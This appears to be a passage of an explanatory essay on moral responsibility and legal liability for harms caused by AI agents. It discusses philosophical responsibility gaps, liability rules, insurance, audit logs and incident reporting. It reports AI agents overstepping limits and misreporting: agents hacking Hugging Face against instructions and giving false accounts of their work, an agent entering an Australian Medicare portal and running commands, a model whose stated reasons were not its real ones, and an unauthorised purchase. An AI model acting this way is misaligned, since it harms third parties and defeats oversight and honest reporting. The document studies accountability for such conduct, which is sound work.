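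- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choice.
- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each killing, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. His conclusion goes further than that of Matthias, who wants society to adapt.

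Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that choose in some stronger sense than being unpredictable. He leaves open what that sense is, and he accepts that the weapons of his day were still like artillery. The invoice agent chooses how to carry out a task, but the bookkeeper sets the task. By Sparrow's standard, the firm is therefore probably in the position of the officer who orders artillery fire. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a harder case, because they pursued targets their instructions had excluded.

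### Responsibility for putting the agent to work

Nobody at the firm chose to pay the packaging supplier, but the owner chose to use the agent, gave it a bank key and set its limits. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we blame him for driving when he knew he was tired. If we can trace responsibility back in this way, the second premise is false, because somebody had enough control over what led to the payment.

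Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without an adequate warning, but calls this a different point. It is a different point from who is to blame for one particular half-hour wait, but it matters a great deal to whether anyone is to blame at all.

We can blame someone by tracing a harm back to an earlier decision only if that decision was bad. Suppose one owner tests the agent on 300 old invoices and requires every payment to match an order, while another gives it unlimited access to the bank account on its first day. Both agents then confuse two suppliers. The second owner deserves blame, but the first may not. Tracing therefore refutes the claim that nobody is ever to blame for what a learning machine does, but it doesn't show that somebody always is. When everyone has taken reasonable care, the harm is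 an accident, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars.

Danaher raises the further difficulty that blame for the earlier decision may be much smaller than the harm. An owner who skipped one test was a little careless, and she was no more careless if the agent's mistake then ruins a supplier.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. The firm's owner could promise her suppliers to explain and correct every wrong payment, so they would know whom to ask for an explanation and their money. The promise settles who must answer and pay, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy, because an innocent person who volunteers to take the blame is still innocent.

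### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Premise 1 is plausible if it requires people to foresee the kind of harm that occurred. Matthias needs it to require them to foresee the particular act. But a builder who leaves a hole in the pavement cannot know who will fall into it, and we still hold the builder responsible.

Suppose the invoice agent confuses two suppliers once in 2,000 payments. The firm makes 4,800 payments a year, so the chance of at least one such error is

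1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 91 per cent

An owner who knows the error rate can be fairly sure that some payment will go wrong, even though nobody can say which one. Matthias rejects this kind of answer in another footnote, because a statistic about how well lifts usually perform is no guarantee against errors. He is right, but we rarely require a guarantee before we expect people to take precautions.

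Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. A description as broad as "something will go wrong" would make everybody responsible for every harm, but nobody could foresee an error as specific as "the agent will confuse these two suppliers in March". A sensible test is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The agent may confuse suppliers with similar names" passes this test, because the firm could match payments by tax number instead of by name.

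OpenAI could not have known that its agents would choose Hugging Face, but two weeks earlier its staff knew that agents were misusing the package server. That was reason enough to act, so being unable to predict the victim does not excuse OpenAI's failure to do so. Whether any particular employee deserves blame depends on what that person knew and had the power to do.

This reply works against the first premise when the kind of harm is already known, but fails when it is new. After a new kind of harm first happens, others can foresee it. For example, any laboratory that now runs hacking tests with a shared server can foresee what happened to OpenAI.

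### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several problems, a gap in culpability, which is their word for blameworthiness. They add three others:

- **Moral accountability.** People may become less able to explain their actions to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient.
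- **Public accountability.** Citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor runs the software and keeps its workings secret.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who build or use a system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The invoice firm could have a gap in moral accountability if the bookkeeper could only tell the paper supplier that "the system" had paid someone else. It could have a gap in active responsibility if the owner and the vendor each assumed that the other checked for similar names. A town council would have a gap in public accountability if it used the same agent to pay housing benefit and couldn't explain a missing payment.

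Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that sometimes nobody is culpable. They deny that learning machines created the problem, since large organisations have long produced harms for which no individual was to blame. Their main objection, which succeeds, is that Matthias's argument proves less than his conclusion suggests. Even if nobody is blameworthy, somebody may still have to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again.

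Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less convincing when they criticise Simpson and Müller, who regard some culpability gaps as acceptable. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think we can treat AI the same way if the risk to each person is as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. That is a serious practical problem, but it does not require a new theory of responsibility. Engineers had to work out standards for bridges too, and a firm that gives an untested agent unlimited access to a bank account is careless by any plausible standard.

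### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument in two cases. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to keep demanding a culprit, so there is no gap in this case either.

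In the untraceable case, Tigard accepts Matthias's whole argument, including its conclusion, and denies only that the conclusion describes a gap. He is right about blame. If the invoice firm took every reasonable precaution, the paper supplier has no right to have someone blamed, but it is still owed €1,840 and an explanation, and there is a gap if nobody provides them. Tigard's argument therefore removes only the gap in blameworthiness.

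In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard also describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* develops the related idea that demanding answers is one way people locate responsibility. When a friend's carelessness hurts us, we say so and expect an apology and better behaviour. The paper supplier can likewise ask the firm why it wasn't paid, and the firm can ask its vendor why the software treated two companies as one. Those questions may reveal a bad decision that nobody knew about, but they work only if the people asked have kept records and have a reason to reply.

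### A gap in deserved punishment

Danaher accepts a narrower version of Matthias's conclusion. He thinks society can close gaps in compensation, for example with insurance or with rules that make someone pay even without being at fault. The remaining gap is in retribution, which means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it. People who are harmed want someone punished, but a robot lacks the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it.

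The first part of this argument is the psychological claim that people want wrongdoers punished. Danaher cites experiments in which people paid to punish those who broke a group's rules, and others in which they matched the punishment to how blameworthy the wrongdoer was. He adds that fines on banks after the 2008 financial crisis did not satisfy the public, which wanted individual bankers punished.

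Danaher also concedes that a strict believer in retribution should see no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The gap he describes arises because people wish to punish someone even when nobody deserves it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that we should distrust the intuitions behind this wish. But Danaher worries that people will satisfy it by finding a scapegoat, which is a reason to take the gap seriously even if the wish is unjustified.

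Few people would want anyone punished over €1,840. The worry applies more to deaths and serious injuries, where people are angrier and a company has more to gain by directing that anger at someone else.

### Harms with many contributors

Several people can also be at fault without any of them being held responsible. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, called this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) defines it as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that several people caused. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the designers had left out mechanical safety locks, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals' reports.

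Suppose four decisions contributed to the wrong payment. The vendor built a harness that looks up suppliers by name, the bookkeeper entered two nearly identical names, the owner skipped a test that would have taken a week, and the developer trained a model that tends to resolve ambiguities without user confirmation. If any one of them had decided differently, the paper supplier would have been paid, so each can blame the other three.

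This is a poor excuse, because each person's blame doesn't shrink as more people share it. If two people push a stranger into a river, neither is only half to blame. We can judge each of the four decisions by what the person knew and how hard it would have been to do better. The owner is probably most to blame if she knew about the similar names, and the bookkeeper least if nobody had told her that names mattered.

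Blame is harder to assign when each decision was reasonable on its own and only the combination was dangerous. It is then useful to ask who had the duty to look at the whole system. For example, before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of its incident response did not. This division does not excuse OpenAI, because a company decides how its staff share information.

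### Blame for the nearest human

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also stresses that automation had left them with little practice for such a situation.

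At the invoice firm, the nearest human is the bookkeeper. Suppose she has 20 minutes a week to approve 100 payments, which is 12 seconds each, and her screen shows the payee and the amount but not the invoice. She approves the payment to the packaging supplier. When the paper supplier complains, the owner replies that the bookkeeper approved it.

The bookkeeper helped cause the error, and checking payments was officially her job. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. An owner who relies on a rushed approval should expect it to fail, so most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the procedure.

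An approver can still be to blame. If the screen had shown the invoice with a warning that the names differed, and the bookkeeper had ignored the warning because she wanted to go home, the mistake would have been hers. It is fair to blame an approver who had the evidence, the time to look at it, and the freedom to refuse without being penalised.

Requiring human approval closes a responsibility gap only if the approval gives someone real control. Sparrow raises the same problem with fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the computer is wrong, it is unclear how responsible the pilot is. A deployer also has a reason to favour approval prompts even if they do little to prevent harm, because they create a record that somebody agreed.

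### Whether the agent itself could be responsible

The third premise has so far excluded the agent from blame. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* takes the usual view that technology lacks the capacities for moral agency, so responsibility stays with the people who develop and use it. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the opposite view. Much of this disagreement depends on what blame involves.

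By an undemanding standard, an act belongs to an agent if it expresses something about that agent. *Owning Decisions* calls this attributability and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires knowledge and control. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 attacked real targets much more often than the other models did, so it is reasonable to say that the attacks expressed something about it. But its developer produced that tendency through training, so attributing the attacks to the model does not clear the developer of responsibility.

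Answerability is more demanding, because an agent would have to give the real reasons for what it did, and its explanation may not contain them. When Anthropic weakened the reason that Mythos 5 had given for one of its attacks, the model's behaviour barely changed, which suggests that the stated reason wasn't the main cause. The invoice firm should therefore rely on its logs and on tests, and it can't meet its own duty to explain by forwarding the agent's account to the supplier.

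For punishment to make sense, Sparrow argues, a machine must also be able to suffer in a way that matters morally, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Retraining a model to ask about similar names is a repair, even though it changes behaviour as punishment is meant to, because it works equally well if nobody regards the model as guilty.

It is also unclear what anyone would punish. The run that made the payment has ended. Thousands of other firms may be using the same model, and switching it off would affect all of them. The firm's own agent is that model plus a harness and a supplier list, and the fault may be in the list.

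*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and to give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. Anyone who accepts this proposal can reject the third premise without assuming that machines have human feelings. The comparison is weakest on what matters most to a victim, because a company has money to pay compensation and directors who can change how it behaves, while the invoice agent has neither. Danaher also warns that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame in order to escape it themselves.

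### Legal status without moral blame

The law can give something legal status without treating it as a moral agent. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued that placing an AI system inside a legal entity, such as a company with no human members, would give people something to sue. On this view, legal status is a practical tool and can be separated from attribution, the question of whose act a payment was.

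Giving an agent legal status would not prove that it was to blame for a harm or excuse the people behind it. The invoice agent has no legal status today, and we can attribute its payment to the firm that put it to work. If the agent became a company, we could still attribute the payment to the firm, just as we might hold a parent company responsible for what its subsidiary does on its orders.

One objection is that a company with no money is useless to the paper supplier. Another is that the firm might set one up to keep its own money out of reach. A fine also deters a human director who wants to keep the money, but it deters an AI system only if someone has built the system to respond to fines. Legal status could help if it came with funds and left the firm's own responsibility intact, but most of the benefit would then come from the funds and the firm's responsibility.

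### The comparison with dogs

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, has compared AI agents to dogs under the law. A dog moves about on its own, and its owner cannot predict every bite. Nobody thinks the dog is morally to blame, and nobody can sue it. But the owner may still be responsible, depending on whether they knew the dog was dangerous and whether it was on a lead. Danaher also mentions that rules on the control and care of animals might apply to robots by analogy.

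The comparison is useful because dogs have the two features that supposedly create a responsibility gap: they are unpredictable and they are not moral agents. People dealt with both long ago by holding owners responsible for their animals. For the invoice firm, limiting the bank key is like keeping the dog on a lead, and having seen the agent confuse suppliers before is like knowing that the dog bites.

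But dogs differ from agents in ways that affect who should answer for the harm. Owners have centuries of experience with the harm dogs do, whereas an agent may cause a kind of harm that nobody has seen. An agent can also act in many places at once, and a stranger can redirect it by email. The comparison also puts too much of the responsibility on the owner. A breeder has little influence over a dog after selling it, but a developer can update a model while thousands of firms are using it. If an update on Tuesday makes the invoice agent more likely to treat similar names as one company, and the agent makes the wrong payment on Wednesday, the developer bears much of the responsibility too.

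## Who should bear the cost of the harm

A wrong payment costs money whether or not anyone deserves blame for it. Without a liability rule, the invoice firm bears most of the loss because it still owes the paper supplier €1,840, and the supplier bears its own overdraft charges. A liability rule can shift these losses to someone else, such as the developer. This compensates those harmed and gives whoever has to pay a reason to prevent similar harm.

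### Five criteria and four parties

People who defend a rule usually cite one or more of five criteria: who controlled the safeguard that should have stopped the act, who knew or could have known about the risk, who profits from the agent, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and who can afford to pay.

| Criterion | User (bookkeeper) | Deployer (firm) | Developer | Tool provider (bank) |
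|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the boundary | Can reject a payment but not change the limits | Sets the supplier list and the caps | Has no access to the firm's list | Decides how narrow a key can be |
| Knowledge of the risk | Sees some of the invoices | Knows its suppliers and its own past mix-ups | Can study how the model fails in general | Sees payments but not the reasons for them |
| Profit | Saves time | Saves wages | Earns fees from every customer | Earns fees on transfers |
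| Cheap prevention | Can query an odd payment | Can hold payments for a day | Can improve the model for all customers at once | Can offer keys that pay only listed accounts |
| Ability to pay | Very little | Up to the firm's own assets | Usually far more than the firm | Usually far more than the firm |

The criteria give different answers even for this one payment. Control points mainly to the firm, while ability to pay points to the developer and the bank. Who could have known about the problem depends on what went wrong. The firm could see that two of its suppliers had similar names, but only the developer could have found out that an update had made the model worse at telling such names apart.

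Sometimes the party that can most easily prevent a harm did little wrong. Railway, for example, did not run the agent that deleted PocketOS's live data, but it could protect all its customers by delaying deletions made through one interface.

People disagree partly because the criteria serve different purposes. Control and knowledge matter because it seems unfair to charge people for harm they could neither prevent nor foresee. Profit matters because someone who gains from a risk shouldn't leave the losses to others. Charging whoever could have prevented the harm cheaply is meant to reduce future harm, while charging whoever is able to pay is meant to ensure that the victim receives money. Ability to pay can't settle the question alone, because the bank would then have to cover every mistake its customers' software makes.

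*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report on harms from AI agents, gives most weight to who can prevent the harm most easily. Developers control the design, the training data and the safety measures, and users usually lack the expertise to change these. This is a good argument for making developers bear the cost of flaws in the model, but a poor one when the harm comes from two nearly identical names in a supplier list, which the bookkeeper could fix in a minute.

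### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, a party pays only if its carelessness caused the harm. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion among legal and technology experts in Washington, lists what a fault-based claim generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm its product or activity causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. An owner who tested the agent on 300 old invoices would probably owe nothing under a fault-based rule but would have to pay under a strict one.

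Fault is hard to prove when there is no agreed standard of reasonable care for an agent. The paper supplier would also need evidence about software it has never seen. Haykel suggests shifting the burden of proof. If a victim shows that the harm resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or good industry practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had followed the applicable standards or, where none exist, that it had reasonable safeguards in place. This would help the paper supplier when the developer keeps information about its software secret, but the supplier would still have to show that the agent departed from good practice.

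Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the firm was careless, but must still prove that the agent caused the harm. Strict liability also affects how much people use agents. A careful firm that makes 4,800 payments a year through agents will cause more accidents than an equally careful firm that makes 48. Under a fault-based rule, neither firm pays others for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, so neither has a reason to consider those accidents when deciding what to automate.

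### When a precaution is worth its cost

Courts need some test of carelessness. A common one is that a precaution is due if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose from its moorings. In a slightly expanded form, leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the loss without and with the precaution.

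Under the earlier assumptions about its error rate, the invoice firm expects to lose €960 a month from wrong payments it cannot recover. Suppose a 24-hour hold on payments costs the firm €150 a month, mostly in the bookkeeper's time. If she catches 80 per cent of the wrong payments during the hold, the firm avoids €768 in losses each month. That is more than the hold costs, so the firm is careless if it doesn't use one.

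That conclusion depends heavily on how well she checks. At the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's testers managed, the hold would save only about €131, less than the €150 it costs. A court that asks only whether a firm had a hold, and not whether anyone had time to review the queue, could reward a useless precaution.

The developer can take precautions too. Suppose it has 1,000 customers like this firm and could halve the agent's errors by spending €50,000 a month on better training. If no customer used a hold, the training would save them €480,000 a month in total. If they all used one, each would lose only €192 a month before the training, and the training would save them €96,000 in total, which is still more than it costs. The hold would also remain worthwhile after the training, because it would save each firm €384 a month and cost €150.

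| Precautions, for 1,000 firms | Losses per month | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €960,000 | €0 | €960,000 |
| Better training only | €480,000 | €50,000 | €530,000 |
| Holds only | €192,000 | €150,000 | €342,000 |
| Both | €96,000 | €200,000 | €296,000 |

The calculation assumes that training removes obvious and subtle errors in equal proportion. Training would add less if it mostly removed errors that the bookkeeper would have caught anyway. When every firm uses a hold, training has to prevent at least 26 per cent of the remaining losses to be worth €50,000.

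### Why charging one party loses the other's care

If the firms bear all the losses, they use holds and the total comes to €342,000. The developer loses nothing when its model errs, so the liability rule gives it no reason to spend €50,000 on better training. Better training is worth €96 a month to each firm and costs €50 per firm, so the firms should be willing to pay the developer for it, but only if they can tell which model makes fewer mistakes. A single firm would see wrong payments fall from about two a month to about one, which it could easily put down to luck.

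If the developer bears all the losses, it pays for the training, but the firms have no reason to spend €150 on a hold that protects the developer's money. The total is €530,000. The developer could require holds in its contracts, but it would struggle to check whether 1,000 bookkeepers were reading their queues.

Splitting the losses equally also fails here. With holds in place, training would save the developer only half of €96,000, or €48,000, which is less than the training costs. For both sides to take care, the developer's share would have to be between about 52 and 61 per cent, a range no court could work out with any confidence.

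A rule that makes payment depend on conduct is less delicate. Suppose the developer pays for the agent's errors unless the firm failed to use a proper hold. The firm then uses one to keep its right to compensation, and the developer improves the training because it pays for the errors that still get through. The reverse rule also works in theory, with the firm bearing the losses unless the developer's training fell below a reasonable standard.

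The two rules differ in who pays the remaining €96,000 a month and in what a court has to judge. A court can fairly easily check whether a firm held its payments and gave someone time to inspect them, but judging whether a developer trained a model well enough is very hard. This is a good reason to hold the developer strictly liable for errors that come from the model, with a defence based on the deployer's carelessness. The developer would probably pass part of the cost on to its customers through higher prices. The choice of rule matters more to suppliers and other third parties, because they never agreed to a price.

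### Developers and the cost to innovation

The best argument for charging developers is that one repair protects every customer at once, and only the developer can investigate how training produced the fault. Senator Josh Hawley made a simpler version of this argument at a hearing in September 2026. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that he wants AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. The argument is particularly strong for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents.

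The main objection, that liability would slow innovation, is weaker than it first appears, because the wrong payments lose money whoever covers the loss. If an agent is worth using only when its maker can leave the losses to others, slowing its spread is an improvement. But courts can misjudge the cause or amount of harm, and a developer that expects to pay for more harm than it causes may withhold a useful product. Liability can also discourage someone who gives a model away and so earns nothing from its benefits. The participants in Keith's report add that liability for models anyone can download is harder to establish once several parties have modified them.

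Some lawmakers have proposed to meet this objection by giving developers immunity, or at least a defence in court, in return for outside audits or public documentation. Haykel warns that private auditors need clients and may compete by being lenient, that an audit can be out of date within months, and that the developers with the most to hide need not take part. Nobody yet knows how to test agents reliably, either. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post reporter, without his authorisation. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases and had cleared the agent for limited release, and an auditor might well have cleared it too.

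### Deployers and the flaws they cannot see

The deployer chose the agent, gave it access to a bank account and set its limits. It also deals with the people the agent might harm. If the deployer is liable, a paper supplier harmed by the agent can claim from a company it already knows, without having to find out which of several software companies caused the error.

But the firm may not know about the model's flaws. Its tests on old invoices are weak evidence of how a newly released version will perform. Making the firm pay for errors it could not have found seems unfair and does nothing to improve the model.

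The usual answer is to compensate the victim first and settle who finally bears the loss afterward. The firm pays the paper supplier promptly, then recovers the money from the developer if the model was at fault. This protects the supplier well, but it protects the firm only if the developer's contract allows such a claim and the firm has evidence to support it. A small firm can rarely negotiate a large company's standard terms.

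### Users and the limits of their means

Users know what they want an agent to do, so they can prevent some harm by giving clear instructions. A user who tells an agent to break into a competitor's mailbox should pay for the harm that results. Users who never bear a loss may also become careless about the tasks they assign and with their passwords.

Most users could not cover much of the loss from an ordinary mistake. If a bookkeeper approves a week of wrong payments totalling €50,000, making her pay may ruin her and still leave most of the loss with whoever suffered it. The case for charging users is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse and weak for errors that someone with more control could have caught.

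Users can bear the loss even when they are the victims. Fowler had logged Operator in to his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. If a court decided that this made him half to blame for a loss of $1,000, he would receive $500 under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to fault. He would receive nothing under a rule that denies compensation to anyone even 1 per cent to blame. Other rules deny compensation only to victims whose share of the blame reaches a cutoff. He would receive nothing if the cutoff were 50 per cent, but $500 if it were 51 per cent. Haykel worries that developers will often be able to argue that the user was at least half to blame, which would leave victims uncompensated and remove the developers' reason to take care.

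### Harms too large for one company to pay

Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that would exceed its assets. Suppose a software company with €200,000 in assets runs an agent that could destroy the records of several hospitals. The damage would be €5 million, and the chance of it is one in 1,000 each year. The expected harm is €5,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than €200,000, so its expected loss is only €200 a year. A precaution that costs €1,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent €2,500 of expected harm a year. But it would reduce the company's expected loss by only €100, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

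Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the company must insure the full €5 million and the insurer charges the expected cost, the precaution lowers the premium from €5,000 to €2,500 and pays for itself. The hospitals would also get their money. But the insurer must be able to tell which customers take the precaution, because if it charges everyone the same, no company can lower its own premium by being careful.

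Insurers would also find the risk hard to price. Keith reports two reasons from the Washington panel: the technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a €100,000 claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing €1 million in total. If the firms' failures are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million in the other. The average cost is still €1 million a year, but the insurer needs much larger reserves.

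The panel also discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed insurance and liability for American nuclear power since 1957. The act now requires each reactor operator to buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, up to a total limit. For AI, five developers might each carry €500 million of insurance and promise to contribute up to €2 billion after a disaster at any one of them. This would provide up to €10.5 billion for a single accident. It would also give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety, which is attractive when developers know more about the risks than an outside insurer does.

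The comparison with reactors is loose, however. Reactors are few, they stay in one place, and each has a licensed operator. A model that anyone can download may have thousands of operators, many of whom would never join a fund. A limit on liability also leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for the worst accidents, which weakens the incentive to prevent the harms the scheme exists to cover. Insurance is reasonable for large financial losses, but it can't do much about an attack that disables a power grid or kills people, so governments need to require precautions against such harms in advance.

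Another option is a no-fault compensation fund, which would pay victims quickly without anyone first having to determine who was careless. But if every developer paid the same amount into the fund regardless of its record, the fund would give developers no reason to improve.

### Records that an agent cannot alter

These rules can work only if someone can find out what happened, so the firm needs a record of each step. A bank statement shows that €1,840 left the account, but not whether the agent misread an email, the bookkeeper approved the wrong payee, or someone tampered with the supplier list.

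| What the firm records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The agent, the run, and the versions of the model and harness | Whether an update introduced the error |
| The user's request and the permissions in force | Whose authority the agent used, and whether it went beyond it |
| The exact tool call and the source of each value | Whether the account number came from the firm's list or an email |
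| The rule that allowed the call, and any approval with the evidence shown | Whether a boundary failed or a person had a fair chance to refuse |
| The bank's reply and the time of every step | When the payment took effect and who could still have stopped it |

The harness should write this record, since a model's own account of its work can be false, as it sometimes was in the July attack on Hugging Face. The record should also be kept where the agent can't reach it. Otherwise, a sandboxed agent that obtains an administrator's password may be able to delete the evidence of how it did so.

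A chained calculation, like the one that protects delegated keys, makes later changes visible. For each entry eᵢ, the harness computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is a function that turns any input into a short value, and it is practically impossible to find another input with the same value. Each value depends on all earlier entries, so if someone alters Monday's payment, the values from then on stop matching. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate all the values. The firm can guard against this by sending the latest value to its accountant every evening, which takes one short message and reveals nothing about the invoices.

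This shows that nobody changed an entry after the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true or complete. The firm may also be tempted to lose a log that would prove its carelessness, so a liability rule could presume against any party that fails to produce records it had a duty to keep.

### Identifiers for agents

A log helps the firm that keeps it, but an outsider, such as Hugging Face in July, first has to know which firm to ask. An agent identifier would work somewhat like a car's number plate. Each request would carry a signed code identifying a registered company, which would keep a record linking the code to the run, model and user. A website could then report a problem to the right company within minutes, and the public code would not have to reveal the user's name.

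The code needs a signature because anyone who wanted to blame a competitor could copy an unsigned one. The registered company also needs a contact who answers. Even then, identifiers work best for agents that use their intended route to the internet. An agent that escapes through a forgotten server may send requests without a code. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but an agent that controls a browser can look much like a person. Identifiers would therefore shorten the investigation of many ordinary errors but help less with the most serious escapes.

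### The Medicare portal and the price of late notice

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of a public product. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's statement, the agent ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

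Documents that the government later gave to parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline in Australian eastern time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, uses for tip-offs from the public |
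| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw |

OpenAI could not have warned anyone in the first eight weeks because it did not yet know about the incident. It found it only after the attack on Hugging Face led it to review billions of past runs, and the way to prevent that delay was better monitoring in June. The four weeks after 12 August are harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The need for those checks justified calling the first report provisional, but not withholding it, because the agency could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI continued them.

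During the delay, the agency was running a portal with a flaw it didn't know about. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Burke's figure is a politician's summary and may not apply to an obscure statistics portal, but if it is even roughly right, four weeks is a very long time to leave a flaw unfixed. Late notice also makes it harder to find out whether anyone else used the flaw, because many organisations delete old logs.

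The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement quoted by IT-Online 18 days later said the model had retrieved some. An agency that believed the email had less reason to replace its passwords. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better, and apologised.

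Some of the delay was on the Australian side. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal was also dated and that the government said it would investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

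Missing records made it even harder to allocate responsibility. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that archived code from the portal had directed visitors to an address that required no password. The agent may therefore have entered through an address that the site itself provided. This would shift some of the responsibility to the agency, but it would not explain why the agent went on to run commands and write files. When Martin wrote, two days after the prime minister's announcement, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not establish what had happened.

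The direct harm was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Most of the cost came from the response, which included a taskforce, a forensic investigation and a review by several agencies. Australian taxpayers paid for this work at first, although OpenAI controlled the agent and had known about the incident for weeks.

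### Incident reporting and independent investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted the 18 recommendations of its review and announced that reporting would become mandatory. The recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

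A duty is necessary because silence can be cheaper. Suppose a report would cost a developer €2 million in claims and lost business, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone else will discover the incident. If discovery costs the same €2 million, the developer expects to lose only €400,000 by keeping quiet. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed €8 million to make reporting the cheaper choice:

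0.2 × (€2 million + €8 million) = €2 million

If companies that report on time faced only half the usual cost, a penalty above €3 million would be enough. According to Head Topics, Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. This protection is sensible for fines but should not extend to compensation, because victims would then bear the cost of rewarding developers for reporting.

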